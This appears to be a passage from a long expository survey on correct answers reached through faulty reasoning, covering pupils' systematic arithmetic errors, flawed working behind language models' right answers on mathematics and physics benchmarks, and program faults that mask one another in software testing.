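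The researchers built this method into a test that told pupils which wrong rule they were using, gave them a short lesson, and tested them again, for up to three rounds. Of the 50 pupils whose results they list, 15 ended with the correct rule, including three who had it from the start. Subtraction was harder to diagnose because it allowed nearly 300 consistent wrong rules. Tatsuoka and colleagues wrote that they would need new methods for choosing the problems efficiently.

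### Marking right answers as wrong

The same research group asked how to score a pupil whose right answers come from a wrong rule. They gave 127 eighth graders a 64-item test after three weeks of lessons on positive and negative numbers. Menucha Birenbaum and Kikumi Tatsuoka had already identified many of the wrong rules that pupils used.

One girl in the study always added the two numbers without their signs and gave the result the sign of the number with the larger absolute value. This rule gave the wrong answer, −10, for −6 + 4, but the correct answer, −19, for −14 + (−5). She got eight right out of 16 problems that represent the different types in the test. From an ordinary score, she would seem to have learned half the material, but she was using one wrong rule for all addition problems.

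Tatsuoka and colleagues call such answers "false corrects". They found that refusing credit for them changes as many as 27 of the 64 items (42% of the test) from right to wrong in some cases. This figure describes the extreme cases, not the average pupil. It counts right answers reached by flawed procedures, but does not show that any errors cancelled. The girl's right answers came from one rule that fits some types of problem.

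Rescoring makes sense only if the diagnosis is reliable. If a pupil used the wrong rule on some items and the right one on others, marking wrong every answer that the wrong rule could have produced would take away deserved credit. Tatsuoka and colleagues therefore questioned whether the same test can both diagnose misconceptions and measure achievement. They suggested that measuring achievement becomes meaningful once pupils are close to mastery and most of their remaining errors are random.

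Statistical models of test results usually account for undeserved right answers with a guessing parameter. In DINA, a widely used diagnostic model, a pupil who has all the skills a problem requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A pupil who lacks a required skill answers correctly with probability g, the guessing parameter. This parameter resembles c in the previous section, the chance that a flawed trace ends in the right answer.

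The model works well if right answers without the skill are like guesses. Suppose that s is 10%, g is 20%, and the pupil has a 50% chance of having the skill before the test. After three right answers, the odds that they have it are 0.9³ to 0.2³, which makes the probability about 99%. But if the problems are 71 − 36, 82 − 47 and 60 − 25, a pupil who reduces the tens and takes the smaller units digit from the larger gets all three right. Under the model, a pupil who can't borrow would need three lucky guesses to do this, which is unlikely, so the probability that this pupil can borrow still comes out at about 99%. The three problems can't distinguish this pupil from one who can borrow.

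Another weakness is that g has a single value for each problem, which applies to every pupil who lacks the skill. Some pupils guess much more than others, and a wrong rule may always give the right answer to one problem and never to another.

An alternative is to treat each wrong rule as a separate state that a pupil can be in, with its own expected pattern of right and wrong answers. Yamamoto (1983), in *Derivation and Test of Predictions of a Discrete Latent State Model*, tested a discrete-state model on data collected by Birenbaum and Tatsuoka, in which 129 pupils answered four parallel problems of each of 16 types. Parallel problems help to separate slips from wrong rules, since a slip usually affects one of the four and a rule tends to affect all of them. They do not help when a wrong rule gives the right answer to every problem of a type.

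### Asking pupils for their reasons

Stanley Erlwanger's *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973) is a well-known study of a twelve-year-old sixth-grader who did well with wrong rules. Benny's school used Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked through the material on their own and moved on if they scored at least 80% on a test. He was making better progress than average, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

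Erlwanger interviewed a student who turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and inserting a decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2, and both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5. The student also thought that .3 + .4 was .07, because each number had one digit after the point, so the answer needed two. This way of counting digits is correct for multiplication, where .3 × .4 is .12, so it would have given him right answers there.

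Benny had also noticed that the answer key accepted only one form of an answer, even when others were equally correct. He took this to mean that answers obtained by different rules could all be right, and that his task was to find the one in the key. So when his answer was marked wrong, he had little reason to doubt his rule. This study of one boy shows that a student can pass a series of tests despite serious misunderstandings, but it cannot show how common this is.

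Interviews take too long for most classrooms, but two-tier questions are a quicker way to ask pupils for their reasons. The pupil gives an answer in the first tier and chooses a reason for it in the second. The wrong reasons come from misconceptions that pupils are known to have. David Treagust described how to develop these questions for science teaching in *Development and Use of Diagnostic Tests to Evaluate Students' Misconceptions in Science* (1988).

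For 71 − 36, the second tier could ask how the pupil got the units digit, with 11 − 6 and 6 − 1 among the options. The pupil with the constructed bug would choose 35 and then 6 − 1. The second choice reveals a wrong rule that the correct answer alone would not. If each tier has four options, adding the second tier also lowers the chance of guessing full credit from one in four to one in sixteen.

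The method depends on pupils choosing the reason they used. A pupil who sees 11 − 6 among the options may recognise it from a lesson and pick it, even though they did something else. Others may calculate correctly but struggle to recognise a description of what they did. The list can also leave out the pupil's misconception.

In a study of five eight-year-olds, Orey compared diagnoses from test answers with diagnoses from clinical interviews, in which a researcher gives a child tasks and asks how they solve them. He found no clear connection between the two, though together they gave a fuller picture of each child. A study of five children is weak evidence about pupils in general, but it is a reason not to treat an interview or a written explanation as simply a more accurate test.

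### Diagnosis with language models

Building a library of bugs by hand takes a lot of work, and the library cannot recognise a rule that nobody has added. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, developed a system that instead tries to construct a wrong procedure by combining basic skills. In a test on answers from about 300 pupils, it reproduced 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes, but these were only 13% of the data. Like DEBUGGY, it relies on pupils' wrong answers, so it has little evidence to use when a wrong rule produces right answers.

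Language models can read written working, which the older programs could not. But to diagnose a pupil's errors, a model must be able to follow the pupil's wrong reasoning without correcting it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* tested this in 2026. The researchers gave models a mathematics problem and a pupil's faulty working, with the final answer removed, and told them to continue the pupil's logic without fixing the mistake.

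The models often corrected the pupil's error instead of reproducing it. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, reached the pupil's wrong answer in only 25.7% of cases, even after seeing five examples of the task, and gave the correct answer in 70.7%. A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, reached the pupil's wrong answer in up to 61.7% of cases. The best result, 70.2%, came from a three-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had trained for the task. It gave the correct answer in only 4.6% of cases.

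The faulty working in this experiment came from tutoring dialogues in which a language model played the pupil, so real children's working might give different results. The experiment also used only working that led to wrong answers. If a wrong rule gives the right answer, a model that follows the rule and a model that silently corrects it reach the same number, so the researchers' method of comparing final answers could not tell them apart.

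*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* also mentions MalruleLib, a library that stores documented misconceptions as programs and uses them to generate faulty working. It does for language models roughly what Brown and Burton's network did for teachers. Because each wrong rule can be run on any problem, such a library could also show in advance on which problems the rule gives the right answer.

### How stable the rules are

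A pupil's wrong rule does not always stay the same for long enough to be identified, although diagnostic methods assume that it does. VanLehn describes a third-grader who answered four subtraction problems correctly and then reached two that required borrowing from zero. On the first, the pupil left the zero unchanged and borrowed anyway. On the second, the pupil subtracted the smaller units digit from the larger. Repair theory explains these as two different repairs to the same gap in the pupil's knowledge. Sleeman thinks such a pupil may have inferred several rules and be switching between them.

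*On the Stability of Students' Rules of Operation* reports a direct measurement of how consistently students apply their rules. In the study, 161 eighth graders took a test of 64 problems with positive and negative numbers. The test had two halves containing the same 32 problems in different random orders. Pupils who had mastered the material used the same rules in both halves, but those who had not were often inconsistent.

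Orey, however, cites a study of children's subtraction in which only two of 51 test papers showed a change of procedure. The difference may come from the subject, since negative numbers give pupils more rules to choose from, or from the stricter test of comparing identical problems. Orey also points out that a program designed to find one rule throughout a test will classify a pupil who learns during it as inconsistent.

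A language model may borrow correctly in one attempt at 81 − 38 and take the smaller digit from the larger in the next. Four well-chosen problems can identify a consistent pupil's rule, but one attempt at each would not be enough for such a model. However, an evaluator can give a model, unlike a pupil, the same problem a hundred times with no record of earlier attempts. Repeated attempts would show how often the model uses a wrong rule on that problem, and varied problems would show whether it uses the same rule on others.

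A list of known bugs may also transfer poorly from one model to another. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that pupils who learned with a number line made quite different errors on the same problems than pupils who learned with verbal rules and stories. Models also differ in their training, so a test that separates the common wrong rules of one model may miss those of another.

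## Correct answers with faulty working in models' mathematical solutions

Language models usually write out their working, so researchers can look directly for errors in it even when the final answer is right. A pupil's test paper may contain only answers, so researchers have to infer the rules the pupil used.

Zheng and colleagues did so in December 2024 when they built ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Half of the solutions had the right final answer, and many of these contained an error:

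| Benchmark | Level of the problems | Right answers checked | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

The rates describe twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families that are now about two years old or older. Zheng and colleagues took solutions from both weak and strong models, so the rates are not those of any single model.

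The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. Three of them looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers kept the solution only if three annotators gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. This may have lowered the rates, since annotators disagreed more over solutions with errors. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions finally labelled "correct", but on only 48% of those finally labelled as having an error, which include solutions with wrong answers.

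The annotators could also mark a step as an error because it lacked a crucial condition or a necessary justification. A solution with such a gap but no false statement doesn't meet the earlier definition of a flawed correct result, so the true rates must be somewhat lower than those in the table. The labels also don't show how many solutions contain cancelling pairs, because a pair needs two errors and the annotators stopped at the first.

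*CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) had found even higher rates with older models, although it counted only objective mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a misread question. GPT-4 Turbo gave the right answer to 56.7% of the problems in the sample, but only 22.4% of its solutions were correct throughout, so about 60% of its right answers came with faulty working. PaLM 2, a weaker model from Google, answered 19.1% of the problems correctly and produced only one fully correct solution.

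These rates are high partly because the answers were easy to guess. Mao and colleagues took 270 problems from a mathematics competition textbook and rewrote many of the proofs as questions with checkable answers. For example, one original problem was to prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime when n is greater than 1. The rewritten problem is to find how many values of n from 1 to 99 make it prime, and the answer is 1. A solver who always gave the most common answer for each type of question would score 33.0% on the whole set, more than some of the models scored.

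Mao and colleagues also gave the models relevant theorems and hints. GPT-4's final-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.9%, but the share of its solutions that were correct throughout rose from 17.6% to 33.8%. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with faulty working fell from 68% to 36%. An evaluator who compared only final answers would have concluded that the hints did not help.

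### Physics solutions from 2026

Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 physics solutions from much stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (15.6%) had an error in the working.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models that debated each other labelled all of them. The two sides often disagreed about whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and this judgement decided the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The 15.6% figure is therefore fairly uncertain, even for these questions.

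The rate also depends heavily on which errors count. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 solutions by the role of the error, and leaving out one group after another changes the result as follows:

| Errors that count | Flawed right answers | Share of the 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Every false statement | 24 | 15.6% |
| All except the 8 in exploratory branches or later repaired | 16 | 10.4% |
| All except these and the 7 false side claims | 9 | 5.8% |
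| Only the 2 that undermine the argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

Seven of the nine solutions in the third row contain a numerical or algebraic error that left the requested answer unchanged. One is the calculation from the first section where a superfluous factor appeared twice and squared to one. If each appearance counts as an error, at least one of the 154 right answers contains a cancelling pair. If all seven solutions contain such pairs, the share is 4.5%. The published data can't narrow this range, because Yeadon and colleagues released their labels but not the solutions themselves.

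The difference between the 15.6% and the 51.8% for Omni-MATH does not show that models now reason more soundly, though they may well do so. The subject differs, and Yeadon and colleagues did not count missing justifications as errors.

In the remaining two solutions, the models reached the right answer without a valid argument. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down", arguing that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. With only two possible answers, a model that reasons about the wrong quantity still has a good chance of being right.

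In the other solution, described in the first section, a model counted the eigenvalues below 14. These eigenvalues give the squared masses of certain particles in a theory with extra dimensions. The solution looks more like a cancellation because it contains two errors. The model wrongly inferred that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs twice, and it then used a wrong frequency to estimate their size. It counted zero and two equal eigenvalues, for a total of three. That total is correct, although the two nonzero eigenvalues below 14 actually differ slightly (11.79 and 11.85).

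The two errors did not offset each other. If the model had corrected either one, both values should still have been below 14, and the count would have remained three. The errors didn't change the count because the threshold was far enough from the true values. With a threshold of 11.8, the correct count would be two, but a model that treats the two values as equal has to count both or neither, so it would answer three or one.

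### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang and colleagues classified flawed solutions in more detail. They studied a small model with four billion parameters, which they had trained by rewarding right final answers. It made four attempts at each of 170 competition problems, and four annotators sorted the right answers with faulty working into six categories:

| Category | Cases | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
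| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Uses an invalid method that gives the right number for this problem |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests a few values and declares a general rule |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Jumps from invalid working to a correct expression |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which is in fact the relevant case |
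| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Makes an error that does not change the answer |

The precondition, overgeneralization and assumption categories, which make up 73 of the 131 cases (56%), consist largely of gaps in reasoning. A solver who divides by x without checking that it is nonzero has written nothing false if x turns out to be 2. The same is true of a solver who tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and then states a rule that is true. More than half of the cases may therefore contain no false statement, and any such case is not a flawed correct result in the sense used here.

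Any cancelling pairs are most likely among the 15 cases classed as outcome irrelevance, which can also include absorbed errors. One example in the grading prompt is a solver who introduces an extra denominator and later forgets it. If all 15 cases were cancelling pairs, they would make up 11% of the total, but possibly none were.

The share of cancelling pairs could exceed 11%, because the numerical coincidence category could contain pairs too. In one example from the prompt, a solver has to find a probability m/n and report m + n. The right probability is 7/22, but the solver gets 9/20, and both give 29. If the solver miscounted the numerator and the denominator separately, the two errors pass the repair test, since correcting only the numerator gives 7 + 20 = 27 and correcting only the denominator gives 9 + 22 = 31. If one wrong method produced both numbers, there is only one error, which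 happens to give the right answer. Adding the 22 coincidences to the 15 irrelevant errors raises the upper limit to 28%. The data can't support a more precise estimate of the share of cancelling pairs.

The overall rate of faulty working again varied widely between benchmarks. Mang and colleagues had annotators check right answers from this model and from a second version trained with a reward for sound working. They found faults in 14% of the right answers on MATH and 53% on OlympiadBench. The rates for two other sets of competition problems fell between these. Gaps in the working count as faults here, as in ProcessBench.

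The researchers also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. People judged the working behind each right answer:

| Model | Right answers | With faulty working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Mang and colleagues chose questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound working. This favors questions whose answers are easy to reach by faulty working, so these rates do not represent ordinary mathematics problems. Each model also answered each question only once, and o4-mini wrote so little that its working was hard to judge.

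Many of the faults here were also gaps. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found a pair by trial, reported that other attempts had failed, and claimed correctly, but without proof, that no other pair exists. GPT-5 overlooked a possible zero denominator on the same question. Only o4-mini made an outright mistake, in a substitution.

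### Two cancelling slips or one remembered value

Mang and colleagues print a solution that may contain a real pair of cancelling errors. The problem, introduced in the first section, is to find where a point started if it is at (−7, −1) after six rounds of a geometric process. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it up by two, and reflects it in the y-axis, so (x, y) becomes (−x, 2 − y).

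The second version of the small model solved this correctly. It used the fact that two rounds return every point to its original position, so the starting point is also (−7, −1). It then checked the answer by applying the process six times. In the third round it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) because it left out the move by two. In the fourth round, the process turns (7, 1) into (−7, 1), but the model wrote (−7, −1), which is the correct point after four rounds, so the rest of the check came out right.

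The model may have left out the move by two a second time. The reflection between the two omissions reverses the effect of the first, so they cancel. Correcting only the first omission would have given (7, 3) and then (−7, −3), and correcting only the second would have given (−7, 1). Both answers are wrong, so the errors pass the repair test.

But the model had also just worked out that every second point is (−7, −1), so it may have written down the point it expected. In that case, the solution contains one error followed by a jump to a known value, and correcting the first slip would have changed nothing in the fourth round. The text of the solution is consistent with both explanations.

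Such jumps are common when a model can produce the final answer without working it out. To measure how often the small model could do this, Mang and colleagues had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The list contained the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on which of the four benchmarks they came from. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty working.

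Chance can't explain these results, even with a list of 64 answers. The answers to problems from AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model also seldom solved problems from the harder benchmarks even with full working, so those problems are unlikely to have been easy. These results are the basis for the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that the model remembered many answers from its training data.

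The difference between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence. The taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps, and if the experiment used the same cases, a few of them could account for much of the difference. The 63% figure is also high, which suggests that in the other categories, too, the model could often have reached the answer without its working.

Pairs of cancelling errors are hard to count from written solutions because a model may have remembered the final answer. In the sum from the first section, the step from 112 + 48 to 150 looks like a missed carry, but the model may have written 150 from memory. To tell which happened, a reader has to correct the product to 102 and have the model continue from there. If it missed the carry again it would write 140, but if it was relying on memory it would still write 150.

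In other solutions, two errors more clearly do not cancel. One problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation, and the only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The small model tried two wrong pairs, then produced the right one without deriving it and tested it only for n = 1. To show that there was no other solution, it took the equation for general n and wrote n² where applying f twice should have given n. With this mistake, its own pair did not satisfy the equation for most values of n, but the model still concluded that the pair was the only solution.

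The model got the right answer from the unexplained step earlier on. It then made a calculation error that seemed to rule out that answer and a logical error that seemed to bring it back, but neither error was needed. If the model had calculated correctly, the pair would have satisfied the equation and the answer would have been the same.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Developers often let a model attempt a problem many times and pick one of the solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether this removes faulty working. They used open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with up to 256 attempts per problem. In the simplest method, best-of-N, a second model scores all N solutions and picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers also tried weighted voting and methods that choose between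 possible next steps while the model writes.

Accuracy generally rose with more attempts, whether people checked the working or a program compared only the answers. But the gap between the two measures remained at every number of attempts. Picking the best of many solutions did not remove the problem, probably because there is no sound solution to pick if the model never writes one.

The gap is wider for Pass@N, introduced earlier as Pass@k, because only one of the N attempts has to reach the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem soundly but reaches the right answer through faulty work in 1% of its attempts. It would usually fail if given one attempt, but with 100 attempts it has a 63% chance of at least one right answer, even though none of its solutions are sound.

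Random guessing can score well if it gets enough attempts. A random guess at an AIME answer is right one time in a thousand, so 1,024 guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. Mang and colleagues gave their small model 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but did so with sound working on only 26.7%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did not guess at random, since it returned to some answers much more often than others. But a score of 58% with this many attempts is no evidence of mathematical ability unless the working is also checked.

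Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when people checked the solutions. Pass@N was much higher than best-of-N accuracy when they counted all right answers, but the gap shrank considerably when they counted only solutions with sound working. A developer who treats Pass@N as the limit of what better selection could achieve would therefore overestimate the possible improvement.

The type of model also mattered. On AIME problems, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate of faulty working than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that specializes in mathematics. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. One of its solutions has seven steps, each with a heading, that describe calculations, such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", without doing any of them. It then gives the right answer, 245. The repair test cannot be applied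 to this solution because it contains no wrong calculation to correct.

Wang and colleagues counted such jumps as faulty, along with logical, conceptual and calculation errors. Their definition says that other errors may offset a calculation error, but they do not report how often this happened. None of their four example solutions contains a clear cancelling pair. In one, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the answer is 3 either way.

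The error did not change the answer here because the solution kept only the whole-number part of the value. That whole number is the second term of a continued fraction, which expresses ∛2 through a sequence of whole numbers, and the question asked only for that term. To find the third, a solver divides 1 by the part after the decimal point and again keeps the whole-number part. The correct value gives 1/0.847, or about 1.18, so the third term is 1. The model's value gives 1/0.318, or about 3.14, so the model would have answered 3.

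In another example, the model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. It misread the definition and used a tower of only four 24s. Both numbers end in 6, because 24 raised to any even power ends in 6. The same mistake would have led to a wrong answer if the question had been about almost any other property of the number.

### Errors that the final answer does not use

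Models that reason at length produce far longer traces than the solutions described so far. The flawed physics solutions with correct answers had a median of ten steps. In the traces Lee and colleagues studied, the model QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps per AIME problem, though these steps were often shorter than a sentence. Such traces contain many false starts.

The 79.6% of erroneous steps that had no connection to the final answer came mainly from approaches that a model tried and then gave up. For this analysis, one language model identified the links between steps, and another judged whether each step was correct, given the steps it built on.

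The models also checked recent steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers about six times. In one trace, a model calculated the mass of a chemical group as 31, stopped to check, and corrected it to 45. Of the steps that the models replaced, 64% had already been correct, but the corrections still improved the working overall, since 84% of the new steps were correct.

The final answer depended on the other 20.4% of erroneous steps, and it was still right for about 30% of these, or 6.0% of all erroneous steps. Two errors cancel in the final answer only if both affect it and it is right, so at most 6.0% of the erroneous steps can belong to such pairs. The real share is probably much lower, because the 6.0% also includes absorbed errors and jumps to remembered answers.

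This limit depends on the links being correct, because an error wrongly counts as unused if the model missed the link between it and the answer. When Lee and colleagues compared the model's links with those drawn by people, the agreement was 0.65, where 1 means the model missed no links and added none. Agreement rose to 0.87 when people corrected the model's links instead of drawing their own, but they may have overlooked some of its mistakes.

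Two errors can also cancel in a part of the trace that the answer does not use. In the geometric problem, for example, the model made its two slips while checking an answer it had already found. If those slips did cancel, they kept the result of the check correct but did not affect the answer, so they would be among the 79.6%.

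## Program faults that hide one another

The repair test is easier to apply to programs than to models' written solutions, because a researcher can correct one fault and run the program again on the same input.

### From a faulty line to a wrong output

Software testers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the code, from a failure, which is a wrong output. A fault causes a failure only if the program runs the faulty line, the line corrupts the program's state (the values it holds in memory), and the corruption reaches the output. Coincidental correctness occurs when the faulty line runs but one of the other two conditions isn't met.

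*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should return the median of three numbers, x, y and z. One line sets the result to y instead of x. Given 2, 1 and 3, the function runs this line and returns 1, when the median is 2. Given 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same line but returns the correct median, 3, because x and y are equal.

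A later operation can also remove the effect of a wrong value. If a variable should be 1 but is 4, and the program then takes the remainder after dividing it by 3, the result is 1 either way.

Abou Assi and colleagues measured how often the chain breaks in Defects4J, a collection of 395 real defects from six Java libraries, each with its fix and a test suite. For each defect, they added one check to the code that recorded whether a test reached the defect and another that compared the program's state with what the fixed code would have produced.

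| What happened in the test | Tests | Per failing test |
|---|---|---|
| The output was wrong | 930 | 1 |
| The defect corrupted the state, but the test passed | 35,466 | 38.1 |
| The program reached the defect, but the state stayed correct | 56,274 | 60.5 |

When a defect corrupted the state, the test failed only 2.6% of the time. But these ratios depend heavily on one library, Closure, which supplied most of the tests. Without it, the ratios fall from 38.1 to 7.2 and from 60.5 to 8.3, and the failure rate after a corrupted state rises to about 12%.

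Closure's tests run much more code than the other libraries' tests do. They call 734 different methods on average, compared with nine for the library Lang, so an error has more opportunities to disappear before it reaches the output. In four of the six libraries, tests that passed with a corrupted state clearly ran more code after the defect than failing tests did, including more conditions and remainder operations. The difference was weak in Closure and in the date library Time.

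In a smaller experiment, Abou Assi and colleagues looked for where the corruption disappeared. They used nine faulty versions of two other programs, NanoXML and JTidy, and found 464 tests that passed despite a corrupted state. In all 464, the corruption was still there when the faulty method finished, and later code either removed the wrong values or did not use them.

The Defects4J figures therefore mostly measure absorbed errors. Each version has only one known defect, so there is normally no second fault to cancel it. Some of the 35,466 tests also involve unused errors, since a test passes if it never checks the incorrect values. The 56,274 tests in the last row are like the example of the median of 3, 3 and 5, where a wrong rule happens to fit the input.

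Such tests can mislead a programmer who is looking for the fault. Tarantula, a well-known method for locating faults, gives a line a higher suspicion score the more its use is concentrated in failing tests. In the median example, including the test on 3, 3 and 5 lowers the faulty line's score from 1.0 to 0.83.

### Planting two faults at once

Researchers study how faults interact by planting them in programs. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. If the existing tests are good, at least one should fail on the mutant.

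Testers usually plant one fault at a time, although real programs can contain many. They assume that tests that catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch a high percentage of their combinations, which is known as the coupling hypothesis. If this is true, faults seldom hide one another from such tests.

*The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, summarises the evidence on whether tests that catch single faults also catch combined ones. In Jeff Offutt's experiments, tests designed to catch single changes to a program also caught up to 99% of pairs of changes and 99% of the triples he sampled. Wah offered a theoretical explanation. He modelled a program as a chain of functions, each of which turns one of n possible values into another, and assumed that a fault replaces a function with a random one. In this model, a combined fault escapes one test with a probability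 of about 1/n and two tests with a probability of about 1/n². Combined faults become more likely to escape as the number of functions in the chain approaches n.

Gopinath and colleagues derive a similar result for two faults. Suppose the first faulty function passes a wrong value to a second faulty function. The output is right only if the second function turns this wrong value into the correct output. If the second function has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ functions it could be, and nᵐ⁻¹ of them do this, so the chance is 1/n. The chance is one half for a function that returns only true or false, but tiny for one that returns an integer from a large range. Lucky answers are rare for the same reason when there are many possible answers.

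Both models unrealistically treat a faulty function as one chosen at random. Gopinath and colleagues point out, about Wah's model, that a small bug in a sorting routine may leave the list in the wrong order but is unlikely to turn the routine into a random shuffle. They argue that their own result still holds when faults are limited to small edits, and they tested this on 25 software projects. When a test detected a fault that was alone in a program, it still failed more than 99% of the time after the researchers combined that fault with others.

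In *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage*, Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer (2016) randomly paired planted changes within the classes of 17 Java projects. Of the 10,153 pairs, 71 (0.70%) passed every test even though the tests caught at least one of the two changes when it was made alone.

At most 0.70% of pairs cancel completely, because in some of the 71 undetected pairs the tests may have missed one of the changes even when it was made alone. Two faults can also cancel on one test but fail another. The tests caught these pairs, so the study gives no upper limit on how often faults cancel on a single test.

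The rate also varied between projects. In ScribeJava, six of 26 pairs escaped. Parsai and colleagues traced the unexpected results there to very small classes, in which the two changes directly affected each other. In a larger class, two changes chosen at random are often only loosely related.

### Combined faults that are harder to detect

Some researchers look for pairs of faults that tests are likely to miss. Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, study strongly subsuming higher-order mutants. A higher-order mutant is a program with two or more planted changes. It is strongly subsuming if at least one test catches it and every test that catches it also catches each of the changes alone.

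They call such a mutant strict if there is also a test that catches each change alone but misses the combination. For a pair of changes, this is the same condition as the repair test.

A short function, made up for illustration, shows how this works. It should calculate how many items a shop has left at the end of a day:

```python
def stock_left(opening, delivered, sold):
    available = opening + delivered    # fault A: opening - delivered
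    return available - sold            # fault B: available + sold
```

Two tests give these results:

| Opening, delivered, sold | Correct | Fault A only | Fault B only | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 10, 6, 1 | 15 | 3 | 17 | 5 |

The function fails both tests with either fault alone, but only the second when both faults are present. Fault A lowers the result by twice the number of items delivered, and fault B raises it by twice the number sold. The faults therefore cancel on days when the two numbers are equal, and a tester who used only such days would not detect them.

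The pair is strongly subsuming for these two tests, but a third test could change that. If the shop starts with 10 items, receives none and sells three, the function with both faults returns 13 instead of 7. Fault A alone doesn't affect the result, because there was no delivery. This test would catch the pair but not fault A, so the pair would no longer meet the definition. The two faults would still cancel on the first test, so the definition leaves out some cancelling pairs.

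The faults in this function can cancel because the second line uses the value that the first line calculates, which is called data dependence. Oh, Lee and Yoo (2021), in *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect*, tested how much this dependence matters in two small C programs, a parking-fee calculator and a task scheduler. They estimated how often changing the value at one place in the code changes the value at another, and grouped pairs of places by the strength of this effect. They then planted 500 pairs of changes per group and repeated the experiment ten times.

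In the group with the strongest dependence, an average of 12.9 of the 500 pairs in the parking program and 11.8 in the scheduler were strongly subsuming, which is only about 2.5%. In the group with no dependence, the averages were 0.1 and 0.6. The averages did not rise steadily across the groups in between.

Two faults can also cancel when neither depends on the other, if a later line combines their results. The probability problem in the previous section may be an example, since its errors disappeared only when the model added the numerator and the denominator.

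Strict combinations seem to be rare. Wong and colleagues searched several small and medium-sized Java programs for all of them. In a version of the game Monopoly, they planted 366 different changes, which can form almost 67,000 pairs. They found 818 strongly subsuming combinations of two or more changes, but only 43 were strict. In a program called Validator, they found 13.4 billion strongly subsuming combinations, but only 281 were strict. The changes in a strict combination were usually in the same method or class.

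The larger counts are weak evidence about cancellation, because a combination can be strongly subsuming without its faults ever cancelling. *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?* (Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues) gives an example from a program that classifies triangles. One change sets a counter to −1 instead of 1. The program then skips the expression that contains the second change, so the test fails because of the first change alone.

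In almost half of the strongly subsuming pairs that Diniz and colleagues found, the tests that caught the pair reached only one of the two changes. They conclude that these changes cannot mask each other. That goes a little too far, because they examined only the tests that the pair fails, and the changes could still cancel on a test that it passes. But they also cite an earlier study in which, for more than 84% of such pairs, exactly the same tests caught the pair and each change alone, so those changes did not cancel on any test in the suite.

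Faults that interact can also be harder to locate. In a small example from Wong and colleagues, two lines of a program were changed. Tarantula correctly highlighted each changed line when the program contained only that change, but with both changes it ranked a correct line highest.

### A wrong array index in an AI-written operating system

Faults in real software sometimes have a common cause, unlike randomly planted changes. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes such a case in a small operating system written entirely by the AI model Claude. Working as a coding agent, Claude also wrote the tools that build the system, including a compiler, which translates C code into assembly language, and an assembler, which turns the assembly language into machine instructions.

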